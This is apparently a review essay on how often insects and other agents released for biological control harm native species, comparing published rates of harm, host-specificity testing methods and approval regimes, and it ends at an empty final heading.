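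*Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (Pemberton, 2000) examined weed control agents established on the United States mainland, in Hawaii and in the Caribbean, and counted those that could complete their life cycle on a native plant.

Two of the reviews covered weed control worldwide. Suckling and Sforza searched the literature up to May 2012 and rated the damage in each case on their five-step scale. Hinz and colleagues started from the world catalogue of weed releases and added theses, unpublished reports and what researchers told them. Heimpel and Cock looked for harm from any kind of control agent, but counted only well-documented effects on whole populations of native species, mainly those shown by field experiments. Most recently, van Lenteren and Bueno drew on a book of country-by-country accounts from Latin America and the Caribbean.

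Unlike the other studies, *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) measures risk rather than the rate of harm. The review groups recently introduced parasitoids by how narrow their diets were.

| Count | Year | What the reviewers looked for | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and Marino | 1997 | Parasitoids recorded on a native insect | 313 species introduced | 16% |
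| Pemberton | 2000 | Weed control agents that develop on a native plant | 117 species established | 15 (12.8%) |
| Suckling and Sforza | 2014 | Weed control agents that attack any other plant | 512 species released | 43 (8.4%) |
| Suckling and Sforza | 2014 | The same, with moderate or worse harm | 512 species released | 4 (0.8%) |
| van Driesche and Hoddle | 2016 | Breadth of diet | 158 parasitoid species introduced 1985–2015 | No rate of harm |
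| Heimpel and Cock | 2017 | Proven harm to a native population | Set beside 283 insect pests and weeds controlled | 10 |
| Hinz and colleagues | 2019 | Weed control agents that attack native or useful plants | 457 species, 1,517 releases | 60 species (13.1%), 122 releases (8.0%) |
| van Lenteren and Bueno | 2026 | Natural enemies of pests with reported harm | 1,099 species, native and foreign | 3 (0.3%) |

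Hinz and colleagues found 60 species with non-target effects, while Suckling and Sforza had found 43 from a larger total. Part of the reason is that Suckling and Sforza left 53 of their 193 cases unrated for lack of information about the damage. Hinz and colleagues also asked the people who had done the work. They included the cases from both earlier weed reviews, so the agreement between the counts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

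### One set of records, six rates

The records that Hinz and colleagues assembled can produce almost the whole range of published figures without any change in the facts.

| What to count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack, per established control agent | 60 of about 288 | 21% |
| Any attack, per control agent released | 60 of 457 | 13.1% |
| Attack on a native plant, per control agent released | 42 of 457 | 9.2% |
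| Any attack, per release | 122 of 1,517 | 8.0% |
| Sustained attack, per control agent released | 18 of 457 | 3.9% |
| Possible decline of a native plant, per control agent released | 2 of 457 | 0.4% |

The figure of 288 is an estimate. Schwarzländer and colleagues found that 63% of weed releases established, and the top row is calculated by assuming that the same share of species established. The rate in the top row is about fifty times the rate in the bottom row.

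If people release a beetle in ten countries and it attacks a native plant in one, the rate of harm is one in one counted by species but one in ten counted by release. Countries often borrow insects that have already done well elsewhere, so safe species are released many times, which lowers the rate per release. The rate per release can also be too high. If an insect had been released against four weeds in one country and later attacked a garden plant, Hinz and colleagues counted all four releases as harmful because they could not tell which one was responsible.

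Failed releases also lower the rate, because an insect that dies out cannot attack anything but still counts in the total. The published rate of 8% covers all 1,517 releases. The catalogue gives a rough level of abundance for 652 of them, and 85 of those (13%) led to an attack on another plant, compared with 37 (about 4%) of the other 865, many of which presumably failed.

Comparing a percentage of released species with a percentage of established species can suggest progress where there may be none. Hinz and colleagues repeated Pemberton's analysis for the same regions with releases up to 2008 and found that 20 of 211 control agents, or 9.5%, attacked native plants. They suggested that better testing might explain the drop from Pemberton's 12.8%. But Pemberton's 117 species had all established, while the 211 included every species released. If 63% of the 211 established, the comparable figure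 is 20 of about 133, or 15%, slightly higher than Pemberton's. The adjustment would matter more for parasitoids. If two-thirds of Hawkins and Marino's 313 species died out, as is usual for insects released against insects, about half of the survivors have been found on a native host.

The rate among established control agents is the most useful of these for deciding whether to release an insect for the first time, because an agent that fails to establish brings neither harm nor benefit. Almost all the attacks are irrelevant to the risk of extinction. Half of the cases that Hinz and colleagues collected involved only one or two plant species, and most were spillover or collateral damage rather than sustained attack.

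Suckling and Sforza noticed that their figures resembled the rule of tens, a rule of thumb about invading species which holds that about a tenth of imported species establish and about a tenth of those become pests. In their data, about a tenth of control agents attacked some other plant, and about a tenth of those reduced a plant population. The comparison makes the two rates easy to remember, but there is no obvious reason why the second should stay at a tenth in future releases, and in the larger collection of cases it is closer to one in thirty.

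### The cactus moth and the harlequin ladybird

Suckling and Sforza's 0.8% rate comes from four insects: the cactus moth and three thistle-feeding weevils, *Rhinocyllus*, *Larinus* and the rosette weevil *Trichosirocalus*. The moth and *Larinus* reached the United States without being deliberately released there. Counting only deliberate introductions halves the rate to 0.4%.

Hinz and colleagues also get 0.4%, but with a different pair of insects. They include *Larinus* because agencies spread it after it arrived and Canada deliberately released it in 1990. They leave out the rosette weevil, whose effect on native thistles Suckling and Sforza themselves thought uncertain. *Rhinocyllus* is the only species in both pairs, and the only one of the four insects that Heimpel and Cock count.

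Heimpel and Cock exclude the cactus moth in Florida because nobody deliberately introduced it to the United States, and they prefer to call it an invasive species there. On Nevis, where people did release it, native cacti were among the targets, so damage to them does not count as a non-target effect. Together, these two rules exclude the only attack that Suckling and Sforza rated as massive.

The exclusion makes sense for judging how well regulators did with the releases they approved, but it is much harder to defend when measuring risk, because control agents are used for their ability to spread. Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of their 457 species had spread to other countries by themselves or by accident. Fourteen of the 67 attacked other plants, and six of those had not done so in the country that released them. A count limited to the places where people meant the agents to go would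 leave out those six.

The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, is missing from the counts for another reason. Growers released this Asian ladybird to eat aphids, which it does very well, but it also eats other ladybirds and spends the winter in houses in such numbers that people consider it a nuisance. Van Lenteren and Bueno list ten Latin American countries where it has established, from Mexico to Argentina. Native ladybirds have reportedly declined in four of them (Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia) since it arrived.

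Heimpel and Cock accept that the harlequin seems to be doing harm in natural areas of Europe, but they leave it out because Europeans introduced it for augmentative control and their review is about classical control. They also leave it out for the United States, where it and another foreign ladybird may have displaced native species in farm fields, because it was unclear whether the effect reached beyond the fields. The BIOCAT database covers only classical introductions too, so it does not list the harlequin's release in Latin America. Van Lenteren and Bueno checked the 387 species that BIOCAT lists for the region and found no reports of harm from any of them.

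The harlequin ladybird belongs in any count of how often foreign insects do harm after people release them for pest control. Counting zero cases for classical control and one for everything else doesn't show that classical control is safer, because the two practices are separated by what people intended. A ladybird that breeds in the wild for decades has the same effect whatever the grower had in mind.

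Indirect effects raise the same kind of problem. Hinz and colleagues left them out entirely because there were so few documented examples. Suckling and Sforza listed them separately, with four cases that might be moderate or worse:

- The knapweed flies that feed deer mice, which they called hypothetical.
- The saltcedar beetle that strips the willow flycatcher's nesting trees, also hypothetical.
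- *Rhinocyllus* taking the food of native flies in thistle heads.
- A beetle that cleared St John's wort, after which other weeds such as brome grasses and yellow star-thistle took its place.

None of these cases is included in the 0.8%. That figure represents four harmful insects, one of which is *Rhinocyllus*. Adding the St John's wort beetle makes five, or 1.0%, and adding the two knapweed flies and the saltcedar beetle makes eight, or 1.6%. Heimpel and Cock do count the knapweed flies, though they mention evidence that the flies began to suppress the weed after about thirty years, once the seed in the soil had run down. If that is right, the mice will lose their winter food and the entry will record a past harm.

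### What the "far less than 1%" leaves out

Heimpel and Cock conclude that harmful cases make up "far less than 1%" of classical biological control. Their ten harmful cases are the mongoose, the mosquitofish, the cane toad, the rosy wolfsnail, the fly *Compsilura*, the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus*, three seed-feeding flies, and *Cotesia glomerata*, a parasitoid wasp linked to the shrinking range of a native butterfly in New England. They compare these with 226 insect pests and 57 weeds that control agents have partly or completely controlled.

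Ten is 3.5% of 283, so the claim must refer to a larger total. BIOCAT and the weed catalogue together list about 7,700 introductions, and ten of those would be 0.13%. That percentage is not a fair measure, however, because the two numbers count different things. Heimpel and Cock counted each harmful species once, for its first introduction, while the catalogues list a species again for every country that received it. Heimpel and Cock would count the wolfsnail's release in Hawaii but not its releases on Tahiti and Moorea. They point out that they counted successes the same way, so comparing ten with 283 is fair.

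The mongoose, the mosquitofish, the toad and the snail, four of the ten animals, are also missing from the larger total, because BIOCAT covers only insects and the weed catalogue does not list them. Excluding them and counting by species gives six harmful insects among roughly 2,850 species of control agent, or about 0.2%. The claim of less than 1% therefore still holds for insects, if only proven harm is counted.

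### Vertebrates

The Latin American records are the only ones of the seven counts that allow vertebrates and invertebrates from one region to be set side by side. Most of the 1,099 species there are native, and van Lenteren and Bueno found no reports that native species harmed anything except, potentially, four wasps that attack other parasitoids. The foreign species break down like this:

| Foreign species | Introduced | Established | Reported harmful |
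|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Insects and other invertebrate predators | 114 | 55 | 1 |
| Parasitoids | 338 | About 145 | 0 |

The three harmful species are two vertebrates, the mongoose and the cane toad, and one invertebrate, the harlequin ladybird. Van Lenteren and Bueno credit both vertebrates with some pest control, and note that people brought them in before biological control scientists had begun work in the region. The three harmful species make up 0.3% of all 1,099 species and 1.5% of the roughly 202 foreign species that established.

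Two out of two is a tiny sample, and a vertebrate release that died out without doing harm would probably have been forgotten. None of the seven counts gives a worldwide total of vertebrate releases, so their rate of harm can't be calculated. But vertebrates account for three of Heimpel and Cock's ten harmful cases, though people have used them far less often than insects. Being a vertebrate isn't in itself the problem, since the ten native vertebrates in the Latin American records, which include birds, fish and reptiles, all reduced pests without any reported harm. The mongoose and the toad were generalist predators released among prey that had never met anything like them.

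Practitioners have long said, reasonably, that the mongoose can be ignored when assessing a new wasp. But a figure that excludes the mongoose does not describe the safety record of biological control as a whole.

### Control agents that nobody checked

All of the low rates count agents with no record of harm as harmless. Suckling and Sforza's rate does this for 469 of 512 control agents, which had no record of attacking a non-target plant, though they acknowledge that most programmes lack studies after release. Hinz and colleagues call systematic surveys of the plants at risk "still rare" and say that records of attack too often come from chance observations. Van Lenteren and Bueno expect that small declines in native insects have often gone unnoticed.

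A rough correction is possible if one is willing to guess how many control agents anybody has looked at. Call that share *c*. If four of the control agents that people checked did serious harm, the rate is

4 ÷ (512 × *c*).

| Share checked | Control agents checked | Rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 0.8% |
| Half | 256 | 1.6% |
| A quarter | 128 | 3.1% |
| A tenth | 51 | 7.8% |

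Nobody knows the true share. If a quarter of the species were checked, the rate of serious harm would be about 3% instead of 0.8%. This assumes that the checks caught every case of serious harm and that unchecked species do harm as often as checked ones. Even if both assumptions hold, four cases are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for weeds. People tend to investigate where they have seen damage, so harmful species are probably overrepresented among those checked. Serious damage to a large plant such as a thistle or cactus is also easy to notice, although people discovered two of the four harmful insects partly by luck.

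The assumption may understate the harm done by insects released against other insects. Almost nobody counts native caterpillars, and most of the 313 parasitoids on Hawkins and Marino's list have never been tested in a field experiment like the one on *Compsilura*.

A lack of recorded attacks in a region can also be weak evidence of safety. Hinz and colleagues found no attacks on other plants in South America or Eurasia, where people had released 14 and 11 weed control agents. If each release had the worldwide 8% chance of leading to a recorded attack, the chance of no recorded attacks from all 25 would be about one in eight.

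### New Zealand's surveys

New Zealand has probably searched for non-target damage more thoroughly than any other country. Its researchers examined the plants most likely to be at risk from each established weed control agent. Landcare Research's *How Safe Are Biocontrol Agents for Weeds?* (2008) lists the results for 25 agents, 20 of them insects or mites and five of them fungi. Six had attacked a non-target plant. A later review, *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective* (Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman, 2017), covers surveys of 33 insects and mites, eight of which (24%) had attacked non-target plants.

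Paynter and colleagues compared this with the 8% that Suckling and Sforza found worldwide and attributed the difference to greater sampling effort. Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* compares it with the 13% from Hinz and colleagues instead and gives the same explanation. By either comparison, surveys find two or three times as many attacks as chance observation.

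Part of that gap again comes from using different totals. The 33 surveyed species are presumably nearly all established, since surveyors have no reason to look for damage by an insect that died out. The worldwide figures include agents that failed to establish. New Zealand had released 50 weed control agents by 2008, and eight out of 50 is 16%. The 24% is better compared with the estimated 21% for established agents worldwide, and a sample of 33 species is too small to distinguish the two. So the New Zealand surveys are weaker evidence of widespread unnoticed attack than they first appear, at least on plants.

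Later research can change whether a release is recorded as affecting non-target species. In 2008 Landcare Research listed no non-target attacks by *Agasicles hygrophila*, a beetle released in 1981 against alligator weed. Paynter and colleagues later reported that it occasionally feeds on two related plants, which botanists had not recognised as growing in New Zealand when the beetle arrived.

Five of the eight species attack native plants, and Paynter and colleagues rated all of that damage minimal or minor. Cinnabar moth caterpillars, for instance, move onto native fireweeds after stripping the ragwort around them. A leaf-mining fly released against old man's beard, a climbing weed, sometimes feeds on native clematis, mostly within four kilometres of the weed. Matthews, Fraser and de Lange (2023), in *Biological control of weeds in Aotearoa / New Zealand*, still counted eight cases, all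 minor.

The surveys found no serious harm among 33 species of control agent, which is good news, but the sample is too small to distinguish a true rate of 0.8% from one of 3%. If 3% of agents did serious harm, the chance that a sample of 33 would contain none is 0.97³³, or about 37%. The surveys would quite likely have found at least one harmful agent if the rate were 9% or more, since the chance of finding none would then be at most about 1 in 22. These estimates assume that surveyors would have recognised a declining population, but they mostly recorded damage to leaves and seeds.

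Two of the four insects that Suckling and Sforza held responsible for serious harm, *Rhinocyllus* and the rosette weevil, live in New Zealand. The surveys found them attacking only the target thistles there. Both weevils feed on native thistles in North America, but the plants around them are different in New Zealand, which had no native plants that the researchers expected them to attack. In Pemberton's review, 36 of the 41 native plants that control agents used belonged to the same genus as the target weed, and four more belonged to closely related genera.

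The rate per species therefore depends as much on where people released the insects as on the insects. Among the releases that led to attacks on other plants, 87% of those in North America involved native plants, compared with 48% in Australia. Hinz and colleagues think this is partly because North America has more native plants closely related to the target weeds. A programme that moved a set of control agents from New Zealand to North America could not expect the same 24% rate or the same absence of serious harm.

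### Is the rate falling?

Hinz and colleagues divided releases of weed control agents into three periods. The share of agents that attacked a non-target plant fell from 18.2% for those first released before 1961 to 9.9% for those first released between 1991 and 2008. The share of releases that led to such attacks fell from 14.8% to 5.3% over the same periods.

The decline counted by species is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.061). The decline counted by release is clearly significant, but releasing insects already used elsewhere with a good record would lower that rate even if newly chosen insects were no safer than before. The best evidence of improvement is the drop in sustained attack, the kind most likely to reduce a plant population. The share of control agents responsible for it fell from 12% to 1%, and the only two from the latest period are a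 gorse moth in New Zealand and the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora* in Australia.

Among parasitoids, diets have narrowed. The figures from van Driesche and Hoddle give the share of introduced species by the widest group of hosts they are known to use:

| Known hosts | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| One genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| A whole family or more | 50% | 40% | 12% |

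Too little was known to classify 11–12% of the species in each decade, and the rest presumably had host ranges somewhere between a genus and a family. The change is large and came mostly after 2005. Part of it could be an illusion, because a wasp released in 1985 has had thirty years to turn up on unexpected hosts and one released in 2012 has had three. But that would hardly account for a jump from 27% to 60% in a single decade, so practitioners were evidently choosing species with narrower host ranges. Nobody has measured whether native insects are better off as a result.

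On Heimpel and Cock's timeline, direct harm to native populations stops with species first released in the 1960s, while indirect harm continues into the 1990s. The 1960s end date depends on which species they excluded. Including the rosette weevil, released in 1974, or *Larinus*, which Canada released in 1990, would make that date later. It also depends on how long people take to notice harm. The experiment that made the case against *Compsilura* came 94 years after its first release, and for *Rhinocyllus* the gap was 28 years. If harm from an insect released in 1995 took as long to notice as harm from *Rhinocyllus*, it would not have come to light until 2023, six years after Heimpel and Cock published.

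### The size of the worst harms

Every rate in these reviews gives each harmful release the same weight. Heimpel and Cock's ten entries include both the wolfsnail, which eliminated around forty species of tree snail from the Society Islands, and a fly listed because it provided food for mice.

Two invented programmes, each making 1,000 releases, show how this affects a comparison. In the first, 30 releases do harm, each causing the loss of one native species. In the second, only ten do harm. Nine of those cause the loss of one species each, and the tenth causes the loss of 40.

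| | First programme | Second programme |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | 30 | 10 |
| Rate of harm | 3% | 1% |
| Native species lost | 30 | 49 |
| Average loss per release | 0.030 | 0.049 |

The second programme's releases do harm a third as often as the first's, but the programme causes more than 1.5 times as much damage. A single release accounts for 82% of its losses. Comparing the two by the share of releases that did harm would therefore favour the more damaging programme.

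The actual record of biological control of weeds is lopsided in the same way. Suckling and Sforza found eleven cases in which a control agent had done moderate or worse harm to a plant species, and the cactus moth, one of 512 agents, was responsible for at least seven. Under Heimpel and Cock's rules, the moth is not counted.

When rare disasters cause most of the damage, a run of safe releases is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that one release in 500 does as much harm as the wolfsnail. The chance that 200 releases in a row include no such case is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. A country could therefore make 200 releases, keep excellent records and find nothing seriously wrong, even though each release carried that risk.

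Benefits are just as uneven, as New Zealand's savings showed, but economists can add them up in money. Heimpel and Cock note that people usually express the benefits of biological control in money and the risks as declines in native species, and that nobody has measured the harm in a form that allows a direct comparison. The comparison is simplest where the target itself threatens native species, because the harm and the benefit can then both be counted in species lost or saved. Even then, somebody has to decide whether a snail found on one island counts for more than a thistle that grows in several states.

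## 1990 to 2026: testing before release, and the cost of not releasing

Nobody can remove a control agent once it is established, so regulators have to judge its safety before release. Entomologists have tested candidate insects on plants other than the target weed since at least the 1920s, at first mainly to protect crops. From about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the country where the insect would be released. Attacks on non-target species have become less common since then, but so have releases. Some practitioners now argue that regulators reject or delay control agents that would do more good than harm.

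### Choosing the test species

Quarantine staff can test a candidate insect on a few dozen plant species, sometimes about a hundred, out of the thousands that grow in a country. Most programmes choose the plants by a method that the entomologist A. J. Wapshere described in 1974. Researchers begin with the target weed's closest relatives, in the same genus, and work outward through its family to more distant plants. They usually add crops and protected species that the insect might meet. A specialist insect recognises its host largely by chemistry and structure, which related plants tend to share, so an insect that refuses every other plant in the target's genus is unlikely to accept one from another family.

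The record of attacks supports this reasoning. In a 2019 review, Hinz and colleagues counted 132 known cases of attack on non-target plants. In 76% of them, the plant belonged to the same family as the target. Of the 32 exceptions, 19 were collateral damage by hungry insects. The other 13 came from five insects with broad diets, released against the weed lantana between 1902 and 1960 after little or no testing.

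The method works only if researchers test the right relatives. From the 1960s to the 1980s they usually chose plants from the target's homeland, as they did for the thistle weevil. Genetic studies have since revised some plant family trees. One suggests that a group of native North American toadflaxes belongs in the same genus as the weedy Eurasian toadflaxes, which would put the native plants near the top of a test list today.

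Rare plants are hard to test because there may be no seed to spare. Researchers at the University of Idaho instead collected the scents of protected plants in the field and used them to test whether an insect would find and accept those plants.

### Cages and open fields

In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with one plant species, so it has to eat that plant or starve. This shows the fundamental host range. In a choice test, the insect can pick among several plants, usually including the target. The most realistic choice test is the open-field test, in which researchers set out potted plants or planted plots in the insect's native range and leave the insects free to fly away.

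*Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) explains why cage tests overstate the range of plants an insect uses in the field. A caged insect does not need to find the plant by sight or smell, be active in the right season, or live in the same habitat as the plant. For example, when researchers tested two leaf beetles as candidates for use against purple loosestrife, larvae placed on winged loosestrife, a native relative, grew into adults. After the beetles were released, observers found a few egg masses on winged loosestrife in the field but no nearly grown larvae.

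The 2014 paper reports no known case of an agent attacking a plant outside its fundamental host range. This finding applies only to plants on which an insect can breed. Agents can still damage other plants, as the loosestrife beetles did when they chewed roses.

Choice tests can err in the other direction. A seed-feeding beetle released against broom had shown little interest in tree lucerne when researchers offered it both plants, but it attacked tree lucerne after the release. Seeds are available for only a short time, so a beetle may be active when the weed has no suitable pods and another plant does, which leaves it without a choice, as in a no-choice test. The 2019 review therefore recommends no-choice tests for establishing what an insect can eat, and field surveys in its homeland for estimating what it will eat.

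### Testing an insect that eats insects

Parasitoids and predators are harder to test than plant-eaters. Researchers can grow most test plants from seed and keep them in pots, but a test insect needs its own food plant, often has to be at a particular life stage, and may be impossible to find or breed. There are also far more insect species than plant species, and many have no scientific name.

Relatedness is also a less complete guide, because a parasitoid may search a certain kind of leaf or habitat and attack any suitable insect it finds there. Avila, Seehausen and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines and framework to assess the feasibility of starting pre-emptive risk assessment*, advise choosing test insects by their relatedness to the pest, their similarity to it in habitat, food, appearance and behaviour, and their value to people.

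New Zealand did not have the brown marmorated stink bug, but inspectors had regularly caught it at the border since 2014. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers tested a possible control, the samurai wasp, by exposing the eggs of most of New Zealand's stink bugs to it in quarantine. The wasp attacked every kind tested except the green vegetable bug, and parasitised between 18% and 96% of the egg masses. The researchers could not collect two native kinds for testing, including the only stink bug species unique to New Zealand.

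Climate models suggested that the samurai wasp was unlikely to live where New Zealand's native alpine stink bug does. In August 2018 New Zealand's regulator approved the wasp for release if the brown marmorated stink bug arrived, the first such advance approval anywhere. Researchers in Australia considered the same wasp unsuitable because it attacks many hosts and Australia has many native stink bugs. Both judgements are reasonable, but New Zealand's depends on the wasp staying out of places modelled as unsuitable for it.

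### Who decides

New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority weighs benefits against risks. The application for the samurai wasp, for instance, included the expected economic, social and cultural effects as well as test results. Australia settles disputes over targets under its Biological Control Act of 1984, and importers there also need approval from quarantine and wildlife officials.

American approval takes more steps, as *Successes We May Not Have Had* and iBiocontrol, a website for North American weed managers, describe:

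1. Researchers send a petition to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture.
2. A technical advisory group reviews it. The group includes federal agencies and officials from Canada and Mexico. APHIS does not have to follow its advice.
3. APHIS consults tribal nations and the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which is responsible for endangered species.
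4. APHIS assesses the environmental effects and, if it finds no significant impact, issues a permit. Some states also require their own approval.

Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues objected in 2014 that American law gave APHIS no mandate to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks. If an insect might feed on a crop or a threatened plant, the agency would probably refuse it, even if the damage would be small and the weed was a serious problem. The rules for insects that eat other insects were less developed. Kaufman and Wright (2017), in *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions*, found that the United States had no comprehensive method for assessing their risk.

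The European Union has no common approval system for insects used in biological control, although it regulates microbes sold for pest control as pesticides. Member countries apply their own rules to insects, so Italy could approve the samurai wasp, but a wasp released in northern Italy can fly into countries that have made no decision about it. American states have a similar problem. California at first refused to allow the weevil that other states were using against Dalmatian toadflax, but entomologists later found it in the north of the state, and it had probably spread from Oregon.

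International rules are mostly guidance. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published a code of conduct for importing and releasing control agents in 1996. Under the code, governments should name an authority responsible for approvals, and importers should supply evidence about each agent's identity, diet and possible hazards. A 2005 revision became the standard ISPM 3, which governments are now revising again. Weed specialists also have a voluntary code from 1999, under which they should monitor both the target weed and other species, and stop distributing agents that do not work.

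### How well the tests predict

In their 2019 review, Hinz and colleagues also checked whether each of the 132 cases of attack was predictable from the evidence available before release.

| Evidence before the release | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed to an attack | 70 |
| Nobody had tested the plant | 58 |
| Researchers had tested the plant and judged it safe | 4 |

These records can give three very different accuracy rates. The evidence predicted the outcome correctly in 70 of 132 cases (53%), or in 70 of 74 (95%) if the untested plants are left out. Sun, Müller-Schärer and Schaffner (2022), in *Fighting neobiota with neobiota*, say that predictions were more than 99% accurate. That figure is possible because four mistakes is a small number compared with about 1,500 releases. But it counts every release without a recorded mistake as a correct prediction, even if the insect died out or nobody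 looked for damage.

The 95% is the most useful figure for judging the tests themselves, though it is probably too high. When it was unclear whether researchers had tested a plant, Hinz and colleagues looked at the tests for other agents of the same weed, and if these did not settle the matter, they assumed the plant was untested. The 58 may therefore include some failed tests. Knowing which plant the insect went on to eat also makes it easier to recognise a warning in old records.

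Predicting which plants an insect will attack is easier than predicting how badly it will damage them. In 21 of the 70 foreseeable cases, researchers underestimated the extent of the attack. Nineteen of those involved the weevils released against thistles in North America.

The four mistaken clearances had identifiable causes:

- Researchers had tested the broom seed beetle only in choice tests.
- They had done the same with a gall wasp released against an Australian wattle, and it attacked another wattle that people grow for timber.
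- People released a different population of the gorse pod moth from the one that researchers had tested, and the moth's season did not match the gorse's.
- A leaf beetle fed on sunflowers after pollen from its target weed had landed on them.

None of the four did significant damage to the other plants. Most mistakes came from the choice of test species. In Australia the sap-sucking bug *Aconophora compressa* attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree that nobody had tested. Entomologists later searched the bug's native range in Mexico more thoroughly and found it on fiddlewood at low density. A search that thorough before release would have put the tree on the test list.

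Test lists have improved. Of the cases from 1961 to 1990, 54% involved plants that nobody had tested, compared with 16% of those from 1991 to 2008. The share that researchers could have predicted rose from 33% to 70%.

### Estimating the chance of an attack

A list of plants or insects that an agent will eat does not show how often it will meet them. Mark Wright and others had proposed multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to an attack. In simplified form,

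expected attack = *P*(same place) × *P*(same season) × attack rate when they meet.

Researchers can give each term a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value from each range, thousands of times over, to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

Kaufman and Wright tested this method on a case whose outcome was already known. *Udea stellata* is a fairly common moth found only in Hawaii. Seven foreign parasitoid species attack its caterpillars, but too little had been published on four of them, so Kaufman and Wright used the other three, all wasps. Entomologists had brought two of these from Texas in 1942 to control a sugar cane pest, and the third had arrived accidentally by 1910. Kaufman and Wright collected what was known about each wasp outside Hawaii and asked what someone using the method would have predicted.

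| Wasp | What earlier records showed | Where it attacked the moth |
|---|---|---|
| *Cotesia marginiventris* | It attacked a mainland moth of the same genus | Only above 900 metres |
| *Meteorus laphygmae* | No attacks on the moth's family | Above 500 metres, mostly above 900 |
| *Trathala flavoorbitalis* | No host records from its homeland | At all heights, least above 900 metres |

The early records gave good reason to expect an attack only for *Cotesia*, and all its recorded attack rates came from farmland and grassland. Because there were no data from forests, the scenario that took these records at face value set the chance of the wasp and the moth living in the same place at zero, and so predicted no attack. The worst-case scenario set that chance at 1 and assumed that the wasp would attack the moth as often as it attacked its usual hosts. It forecast low rates at high elevation, but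 the real rates there were higher than its forecast for any elevation.

The likely reason is that the sugar cane pest and the wasps' other preferred hosts live mostly at low and middle elevations. Higher up, *Cotesia* and *Meteorus* have fewer of these hosts and use native caterpillars instead. A regulator who checks only where the pest lives could miss the places where native species are most at risk. New Zealand's climate model for the samurai wasp did at least estimate where the wasp itself could live.

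Estimates of harm also depend on how researchers measure attacks. They can count the share of collected caterpillars that contain a wasp, or estimate the share of a whole generation that the wasp kills, allowing for other causes of death. In simulations for *Trathala*, the first measure ranged from 0 to 59% and the second from 0 to 15%. Kaufman and Wright cite about 40% as the level at which a natural enemy begins to control a population. The first measure had a 28% chance of exceeding that level, while the second never reached it. Generation-based figures are therefore better for judging harm, but they require researchers to follow groups of caterpillars through their lives.

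### Can a control agent evolve a new diet?

Testing an insect before release may not show which plants its descendants will attack. Kayri Havens, who had measured weevil damage to Pitcher's thistle, told Undark in 2025 that many insects facing starvation will evolve a preference for a slightly different plant. George Heimpel replied that he knew of no recorded case of a specialist moving to an entirely new kind of host, though he accepted that host ranges evolve. Quentin Paynter, who studies weed control in New Zealand, said that a jump to a plant outside the fundamental host range would require several genetic changes and was "vanishingly rare".

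The two sides are partly discussing different plants. Paynter's argument applies to plants that an insect cannot live on at all, while Havens's concern is greatest for plants that it can live on but usually ignores. A small change in preference might bring such a plant into the insect's diet, and that is much easier to evolve than the ability to live on a new plant. If so, a choice test shows how the insect behaves now, while a no-choice test gives a better idea of what its descendants might eat. Regulators therefore have good reason not to ignore cage results, even though cages exaggerate the present danger.

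Entomologists released several strains of the saltcedar beetle in the American West, and crosses between them might eat a wider range of plants than their parents. Follow-up studies have so far found little sign that the beetle uses native plants more than the original tests suggested.

Nobody has recorded such an evolutionary jump, but this is only moderately reassuring because few programmes look for one. Sun and colleagues describe a way to test for it before release. Researchers expose an insect to a new plant over many generations in quarantine, then check its behaviour and genes for signs of adaptation. Such experiments can show that adaptation is possible, but even if a small laboratory population fails to adapt, millions of insects in the field might still do so.

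### Five releases that regulators would probably refuse

The 2019 review counted attacks that happened, so it could not show how often regulators turn down an insect that would have been harmless. In 2014, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues approached that question by looking back at five successful programmes, and concluded that American regulators would refuse all five if researchers applied again.

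| Target and control agent | Plant that would probably block approval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| St John's wort; a leaf beetle | An ornamental St John's wort | The weed fell to under 1% of its former area in California, and nurseries still sell the ornamental |
| Field bindweed; a gall mite | Protected relatives in California | Bindweed fell by over 95% in many parts of Texas, and the mite has not reached the protected plants |
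| Purple loosestrife; two leaf beetles | Crepe myrtle, an ornamental tree | Loosestrife fell by 90% at several sites, and crepe myrtles more than about 50 metres from an infested stand had almost no damage |
| Dalmatian toadflax; a stem weevil | A native toadflax that Ohio lists as endangered | The weed declined in the north-west, and nobody has reported an attack on the native toadflax |
| Tropical soda apple; a leaf beetle | Eggplant | The weed declined by up to 90% in dense stands, and nobody has reported damage in Florida's eggplant fields |

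The soda apple case is the strongest, and all of its evidence was available before the release. In cage tests the beetle laid an average of 68 eggs on soda apple and 0.2 on eggplant, and a few larvae grew to adulthood on eggplant. Researchers then searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in South America and found none of the beetles. In Argentina, the beetles ignored eggplant planted in the open near them.

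The bindweed and toadflax cases are weaker because the agents have not come into contact with the plants at risk. The bindweed mite has never reached California's rare bindweeds, so it has not been shown to be safe for them. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues accept that both agents would need more testing before a new decision.

The 2014 paper uses five cases, chosen partly because the agents had turned out to be safe. It leaves out *Rhinocyllus* because it harmed native thistles. The cases show that the current approach would sometimes block a good release, but not how often. Estimating that would require knowing what became of all the insects that would fail today's tests, including *Rhinocyllus*.

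Even heavy feeding on a native plant can be worth accepting when the target weed harms that plant more than the control agent does. A flea beetle released against leafy spurge, a Eurasian weed, also attacked a native spurge growing among it. In 1999, 87% of the native spurge plants showed feeding damage, and more than a third of the heavily damaged ones died. By 2002, the weed's cover had fallen from over 50% to under 6%, and the native spurge had increased from 31 plants to 542, fewer than 3% of them damaged.

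### The cost of doing nothing

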